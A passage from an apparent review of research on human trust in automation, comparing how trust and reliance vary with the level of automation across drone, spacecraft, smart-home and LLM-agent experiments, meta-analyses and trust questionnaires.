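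Reversibility is also missing, although it can change reliance without changing trust. If r is the agent's reliability, C the time needed to fix a mistake and a the time needed to check an action in advance, a check that catches every mistake is worthwhile when (1 − r)C is greater than a. Suppose an agent is right 95% of the time and a check takes 10 seconds. If a misplaced file takes a minute to put back, fixing mistakes takes an average of 3 seconds per action, so the user should let the agent act unchecked. If a bad email takes an hour to put right, the average is 180 seconds, so the user should check every email, despite trusting the agent just as much.

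An account of trust in these systems should also include purpose, which Lee and See treat as one of the three bases of trust. A fighter pilot may know exactly when the collision avoidance system will act and still misuse it by treating an emergency system as a combat aid. The user of an AI agent also needs to know whose goals it serves, for instance when it recommends a product that its developer sells. No experiment described here varied purpose while keeping performance constant, so it is only a reasonable guess that purpose affects reliance. A researcher could test this by giving two groups the same agent with the same performance record, telling one group that the developer earns a commission on the agent's purchases, and comparing how often each group lets it buy something without asking.

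## Comparing levels directly: experiments and questionnaires

Most research on trust deals with one kind of automation at a time, so if results for an alarm differ from those for an automatic controller, the cause may be the tasks or the users. A direct test of transfer changes the level or stage of automation and keeps everything else the same. Several experiments come close.

The level of automation could affect how much people trust a machine or which factors their trust depends on. Suppose people rate their trust in an advisory machine at 5 out of 7 and in a machine that acts alone at 4, and a clearer display raises both ratings by one point. People trust the advisory machine more, but understandability matters equally for both, so that factor applies at both levels. If the clearer display raised only the advisory machine's rating, the factor would not apply at both levels, even if both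 machines had started at 5.

### What has to stay the same

Chien, Lewis and colleagues, in *Influence of Culture, Transparency, Trust, and Degree of Automation on Automation Use*, use three thermostats to illustrate the problem. A conventional thermostat shows the temperature and the setting, and switches the heating on and off itself. A manual one shows the same information, but the user has to press the button. An opaque one controls the heating but shows nothing, so the user has to judge by how warm the house feels.

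The manual and conventional thermostats differ in level but are about equally easy to predict. The conventional and opaque ones have the same level but differ in complexity. If we compared only the manual and opaque thermostats, level and complexity would both differ.

Their experiment included a version of each. They recruited 360 students, 120 each from the United States, Taiwan and Turkey, to direct five simulated drones without letting them collide or enter danger zones. One group saw each predicted conflict highlighted on the map and had to plot a detour by hand. A second group was only offered a new route, which they could accept with a click but could not see beforehand. A third group got both the highlighting and the offer, and a fourth had no help. All three aids used the same conflict detector, which gave false alerts 10% of the time, so they were equally reliable.

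Manzey and colleagues had similar control in their simulated space capsule, where three aids gave the same diagnoses but did different amounts of the remaining work. They did not measure trust when comparing the aids, so the experiment can show only how the level of automation affects reliance.

Pak, Rovira and colleagues (2016), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?*, ran a broader but less controlled study. They asked 146 people to read 16 short stories about everyday technology and rate, from 1 to 7, whether the character in each story should trust it. The participants were students, cadets at the US Military Academy, and older adults. The stories covered consumer electronics, banking, transport and health. The technology gave information in half the stories and made a decision or acted in the rest. It also worked well in half the stories and failed in the rest.

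However, each story described a different device. In the health stories, a blood pressure cuff and a glucose meter gave information, while a pacemaker and an insulin pump acted. A pacemaker that fails can kill its user, so a lower rating for it might reflect the danger rather than the stage of automation.

### How much people trust each level

Participants in the drone experiment trusted highlighting alone the most, unexplained offers of a new route the least, and the combination somewhere in between. Adding highlighting to the offers clearly raised trust, while adding offers to the highlighting lowered it only slightly. The second difference barely reached statistical significance and came mainly from the Turkish students. Complexity therefore affected trust more than the level of automation did. But none of these aids could act without the user's consent, so the experiment covers only the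 lower half of the ten-level scale.

Pak and colleagues found that people trusted technology that gave information (average rating 5.1) more than technology that decided or acted (4.3). Almost all of this difference came from the cadets in the study.

| Group | Gives information | Decides or acts | Works well | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 4.5 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| Cadets | 5.8 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
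| Older adults | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

The cadets' ratings differed most for health technology, at 6.2 for devices that gave information and 2.7 for those that acted. Pak and colleagues suggest that experience with military systems, where errors can be grave, may have made cadets wary of machines that decide. In banking, however, older adults trusted automatic decisions more than information.

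Earlier studies also disagree about whether trust rises or falls with the level of automation. Pak and colleagues had expected people to trust decision automation more, because Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman had found this in 2007 with students in a simulated command-and-control task. Chien and colleagues cite research in which people trusted a system that asked for consent (level 5 on the ten-level scale) more than one that acted unless they objected (level 6).

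Halvachi, Nazari Shirehjini and colleagues (2023) tested a wider range of levels in *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation*. Their participants did household tasks in an online 3D simulation of a smart home and then completed a trust questionnaire.

| Level | What the home did | Average trust score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Carried out the user's commands | 6.71 |
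| 1 | Gave information or suggestions | 5.12 |
| 2 | Acted after the user confirmed | 6.35 |
| 3 | Acted without asking or telling the user | 5.83 |

Level 1 had the lowest score, so trust did not simply fall as the machine gained authority. Nagging may partly explain the low score, since one version of level 1 showed a warning about energy use every 30 seconds. But the frequency of the home's responses had no significant effect on trust overall. The averages are also uncertain because Halvachi and colleagues analysed only 128 of the 324 responses after removing those they considered unreliable, which left eight people for each combination of conditions.

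An experiment with an AI agent also found that trust did not follow the level of automation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, had 450 US adults use an agent that wrote messages for them in a group chat with simulated colleagues or relatives. For some participants, the agent asked for approval before sending each message, while for others it sent everything without asking. For a third group, it asked only when it detected sensitive information.

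Among people whose agent had all the personal information they had supplied, trust in the agent that asked only about sensitive messages was 0.49 points higher on a seven-point scale than trust in the one that always asked. Trust in the agent that never asked was about the same as in the one that always asked. Averaging the two extremes would have hidden the benefit of asking only about sensitive messages.

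These experiments give no general rule for how much trust to expect at a given level of automation. They differ in what the user loses when the machine takes over. A drone operator who accepts an unseen route loses the chance to check it, whereas someone whose agent sends harmless messages automatically loses little and saves some effort.

### Which factors matter at each level

The drone experiment gives the clearest evidence that complexity changes the role of trust. When offers came without explanation, participants who trusted the system more accepted more routes, with a correlation of 0.30. When highlighting showed the reason for each offer, the correlation was 0.09 and not statistically significant. Both groups had the same authority to accept or refuse, so the level of automation cannot explain the difference.

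This supports the premise that trust guides reliance when people cannot fully understand a machine. Participants who could see the conflict could judge each offer by looking at the map. American and Turkish students also accepted about 13 offers on average when they could see the reason, compared with 5 or 6 when they could not. Taiwanese students accepted many offers either way.

The difference between the correlations is less certain than it looks. Each correlation uses 180 pairs of scores, two from each of 90 participants. If all the pairs were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. But two pairs from the same person are not independent, and counting each person only once raises the figure to about 15%. The correlation for unexplained offers also varied by country, from 0.17 in Taiwan (not significant) to 0.44 in Turkey.

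The experiment does not show whether the level of automation changes the role of trust in the same way, because participants who had only the highlighting received no offers to accept.

Manzey and colleagues varied both the aid's level of automation and the complexity of the faults. Before ordering a repair, operators could check the aid's diagnosis against the capsule's readings. They made 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults, 93.1% for faults of medium complexity and 91.1% for the most complex. The aid's level made no difference for simple and medium faults. For the most complex faults, operators whose aid also carried out repairs made fewer of the necessary checks than the other two groups.

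High authority therefore reduced checking only when checking was hard, so neither level nor complexity alone would have predicted the result. Practice may explain part of this result. Operators with the most automated aid tended to skip the step of intervening in the equipment. They had less occasion to do that kind of work themselves because the aid did it after each diagnosis.

Operators with the most automated aid also ordered the right repair sooner, after about 21 seconds compared with 28 for the others. But they were no more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. Six of the 14 operators with the diagnosis-only aid accepted its first wrong diagnosis, as did seven with the aid that gave advice and five with the aid that also acted. Only one of the 14 operators without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault.

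Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found that the level of automation changed the effect of an aid's errors. As Manzey and colleagues describe it, their command-and-control experiment compared an aid that organised information with three that supported decisions to different degrees. All four improved decisions when they were accurate. When an aid was wrong, people decided less accurately than they did without help, most of all when it recommended a single best decision. Sarter and Schroeder found a similar pattern in 2001 among pilots dealing with ice on an aircraft. Wrong information did more harm when the aid also recommended a response than when it only identified where the ice was.

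These results show that reliability matters more to performance at higher levels of automation, but they don't show that users' trust depends on it more. Pak and colleagues report that in Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman's experiment, trust did not vary with reliability. An aid's errors can therefore harm performance more without people trusting it any less.

Pak and colleagues' own experiment found a statistically significant interaction between stage and reliability, meaning that the effect of reliability on trust differed by stage. The effect size was 0.08, on a scale where 1 would mean that the interaction explained all the remaining variation. They followed up only effects above 0.14, so they do not say at which stage reliability mattered more. The effect of reliability depended much more on the user than on the stage. Students rated technology that worked well about two points higher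 than technology that failed, while cadets and older adults rated the two almost the same. *Investigating Automation Level and Automation Reliability in Hybrid Automation Systems* (2025) also varies level and reliability together, as this question requires.

In the smart home, the effect of interaction conflicts on trust depended on the level of automation. Halvachi and colleagues use "interaction conflict" to mean that the home contradicts what the user has just done, such as by turning off a light the user has just turned on, in order to save energy. At level 3, frequent conflicts lowered the average trust score by about 1.8 points, compared with about 0.2 on average across the other levels.

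Halvachi and colleagues conclude that conflicts do more damage at higher levels. But at levels 0 and 1 the home only obeys commands or makes suggestions. It cannot act against the user, so such conflicts should not occur. Part of the difference may therefore come from what the home can do at each level.

Zhang and colleagues found that people's trust in an agent depended less on its access to their personal information when it asked them to approve only sensitive messages rather than every message. When it asked about every message, people trusted it almost a full point more if it had none of their personal information than if it had all of it. People felt more in control of the agent that asked only about sensitive messages, by about half a point on a five-point scale, although they approved fewer of its messages. Zhang and colleagues' analysis suggests that this feeling of control explains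 why privacy mattered less.

Asking only about sensitive messages may also have helped people notice problems. With the agent that did this, 68% of participants correctly judged whether it had revealed something sensitive, compared with 62% when the agent always asked and 58% when it never asked. But this works only if the agent can recognise sensitive information. Zhang and colleagues replaced 14 participants for whom the detector had made only mistakes, so the results apply to an agent whose detector mostly works. Participants who saw the detector miss something trusted the agent about 0.6 points less than those who did not.

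The smart-home and AI-agent experiments show that changing the level of automation can change what trust depends on. Conflicts and control are not on Sheridan's list, however, so the experiments do not show whether understandability, familiarity or most of his other factors become more or less important.

### What the meta-analyses average together

Meta-analyses combine results from many experiments, so they can detect effects that single experiments miss. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016), by Schaefer and colleagues, pooled 164 comparisons between groups from 30 studies and 63 correlations from 16 studies. On average, changing a property of the automation changed trust by 0.53 standard deviations, and changing something about the user changed it by 0.49. Correlations with trust averaged 0.41 for properties of the automation but only 0.16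 for properties of the user.

These figures support the idea that trust depends on a machine's properties. They do not show whether the same properties matter at every level of automation, because each average mixes different kinds of machines. Suppose understandability changes trust by 0.8 standard deviations for decision aids and 0.2 for alarms. If three-quarters of the studies used decision aids and the rest used alarms, the average would be 0.65, which is too low for decision aids and too high for alarms.

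According to Pak and colleagues' summary of Hoff and Bashir's 2015 review, 95 of the 127 studies concerned automation that selects decisions, 25 automation that analyses information, five automation that acts, and two automation that gathers information. Lists of trust factors may seem to fit decision aids better partly because researchers have mostly studied such aids. Hoff and Bashir suspected that researchers chose these systems because their complexity might require more trust. If so, the imbalance is itself a sign that trust matters more for them.

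*Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a later meta-analysis by Kaplan and colleagues, covers 65 articles and compares chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and algorithms that have no body. It finds that many factors predict trust, including an AI's reliability and how human it seems, and that some of these factors are unrelated to how well the AI performs.

The four kinds of system do not correspond to levels of automation. One automated vehicle may only keep its lane while another drives without supervision, and a chatbot may suggest an email or send it. Some machines change level during a task. Moray, Inagaki and Itoh's 2000 study, which Kaplan and colleagues cite, concerns trust and self-confidence in adaptive automation, where the division of work between person and machine changes with conditions. To compare levels, a meta-analysis would have to record who chose each action and whether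 the user could stop it, then estimate the effect of each trust factor separately for each arrangement.

### A questionnaire made from words

Comparisons between levels also assume that a trust score means the same thing at each level. The smart-home and AI-agent experiments both used the 12-item scale by Jian and colleagues, one of the most widely used trust scales. Users judge, for example, whether a system is deceptive, reliable or dependable, and whether they are familiar with it.

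Jian and colleagues developed the scale without asking anyone to use a machine. Seven graduate students helped them collect and sort words about trust, which left 96 words. The researchers then asked 120 people how closely each word was related to trust or distrust. Some participants considered trust in general, some trust between people, and some trust in automated systems. For each kind of trust, the researchers kept the ten words most positively related to it and the ten most negatively related. Many of these words overlapped, so 30 remained.

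Another 30 people rated how similar these words were in 435 pairs. Cluster analysis, a statistical method, then grouped the words that people considered similar. Jian and colleagues wrote the 12 items from the groups that emerged for automated systems. For instance, "cruel" and "harm" formed one group, which became an item about whether the system's actions will have a harmful outcome.

This procedure favours words that are close in meaning to "trust" over properties that cause it. Robustness, understandability, usefulness and dependence were among the 96 words, but none reached the final 30, so the scale has no item about understanding.

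Unlike the seven students, the larger group connected familiarity with trust, placing it among the five words most closely related to trust in automated systems.

The people who rated the words each had to imagine an automated system. Someone thinking of a cash machine and someone thinking of an autopilot might both have connected "reliability" with trust. Their agreement does not show that users of the two machines would interpret a question about reliability the same way.

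### Measurement invariance

A questionnaire has measurement invariance across levels if people with the same trust give the same answers on average, whichever level of automation they are rating. A simple model for each item is:

answer = a + b × trust + error

Here a is the item's baseline, and b is how much the answer rises when trust rises by one point. Each item needs the same a and b at every level for a researcher to compare average scores between levels, and at least the same b to compare how strongly a factor affects trust.

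A different baseline can make two equally trusted systems score differently. Suppose drivers trust a fuel warning light exactly as much as office workers trust a new AI agent. When asked on a seven-point scale whether they are familiar with the system, the drivers answer 7 and the office workers answer 3. If the other 11 answers match, the light still scores 0.33 points higher on average.

A difference in b can make a trust factor look weaker than it is. People may all give the same answers when asked whether a warning light is deceptive, behaves in an underhanded way or has integrity, however much they trust it. If the answers to three of the 12 items don't change with trust, a one-point rise in trust raises the average score by only 0.75. A factor that affects trust equally in the light and in an AI agent would then seem a quarter weaker for the light, provided the answers to all 12 items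 do change with trust for the agent. The questionnaire could therefore create the impression that trust factors fit complex systems better.

The problem is probably smaller when people rate versions of the same machine. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, one of the 12 questionnaire items was whether the agent "provides security". People whose agent checked for sensitive information might agree simply because they had seen the feature. But even a three-point rise on that item would raise the average by only 0.25, about half the difference in trust found in the experiment.

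To test for invariance, researchers give the questionnaire to people using each level of automation and fit the model twice, once with separate values of a and b for each level and once with the same values for all. If the shared values fit much worse, the scores are not directly comparable. The test requires far more than eight people per condition. Chien and colleagues validated their trust questionnaire in three countries, which helps rule out differences of language and culture but does not show that it works the same way at different levels.

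Halvachi and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.91, which means that, across the whole sample, people who scored high on one item tended to score high on the others. The items could still relate to one another differently at level 0 and level 3. Their rules for removing unreliable responses also excluded anyone whose answers to "I can trust this home" and "I think the home is reliable" differed by more than two points, on the assumption that the statements mean much the same. But someone could sensibly consider a home reliable and still not trust it, for instance because it reliably turned off the lights against their wishes. The rule therefore removed the people most likely to show that reliability and trust can differ at a high level of automation.

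Researchers also often reword questionnaires to suit their systems, replacing "the system" with "this home" or "this AI agent". *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the "Trust in Automated Systems Scale"* (2025) warns that altering parts of a validated questionnaire can easily undermine it. Replacing a noun is a mild change, but dropping items that make no sense for a simple device would mean using a different questionnaire at each level.

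### Two questionnaires, two answers

Even at a single level of automation, different questionnaires can give different results. In 2017, Chancey and colleagues adapted Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire to match Lee and See's three bases of trust. They used items on reliability to represent performance, items on understandability to represent process, and items on faith to represent purpose.

Across four experiments, 129 students completed both Chancey and colleagues' scale and Jian and colleagues' scale after using an imperfect alarm in a simple flight simulator. Their scores on the two were only weakly related. In three of the four experiments, a change in the task appeared to affect trust on one scale but not the other. In one of these, a harder task lowered trust on Chancey and colleagues' scale but not on Jian and colleagues'.

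The items about distrust were the main cause. When Jian and colleagues asked people about words, ratings for trust and distrust were almost perfect opposites, with a correlation of −0.95. But among the students who had used the alarm, distrust was largely separate from trust, and it predicted none of the three bases on the other scale. A user can be confident that an alarm usually works and still be wary of it, so combining both kinds of item into one score can hide a change in either.

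This matters for comparing levels because giving automation more authority might increase wariness without reducing confidence. A single score would then show a small fall in trust, and a scale without distrust items might show no change. But all four experiments used the same kind of alarm, so they do not show whether the relationship between the two scales changes with level.

### Comparing behaviour instead of answers

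Researchers can avoid some of these problems by recording what people do, but the behaviour they can record also changes with the level of automation. Chien and colleagues could count accepted routes only for the two aids that suggested routes. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, people whose agent never asked for approval had no way to intervene, so their behaviour during the chat could not show whether they trusted the agent.

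Manzey and colleagues' count of necessary checks is easier to compare across the three aids, because they all gave the same diagnoses and operators could check them against the same readings. But the count overstates how carefully people checked. Of the 18 operators who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had looked at every reading needed to show that it was wrong. Those 11 spent less time on each reading than the operators who noticed the mistake.

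In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues measured both trust and checking, using only the most automated aid. Trust fell sharply among operators who saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start, and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. These operators still made 97.4% of the necessary checks throughout, compared with 92.0% among operators who had not seen an early mistake. Of the 44 operators who had seen the aid fail before, two followed its wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, compared with nine of the 44 who had not.
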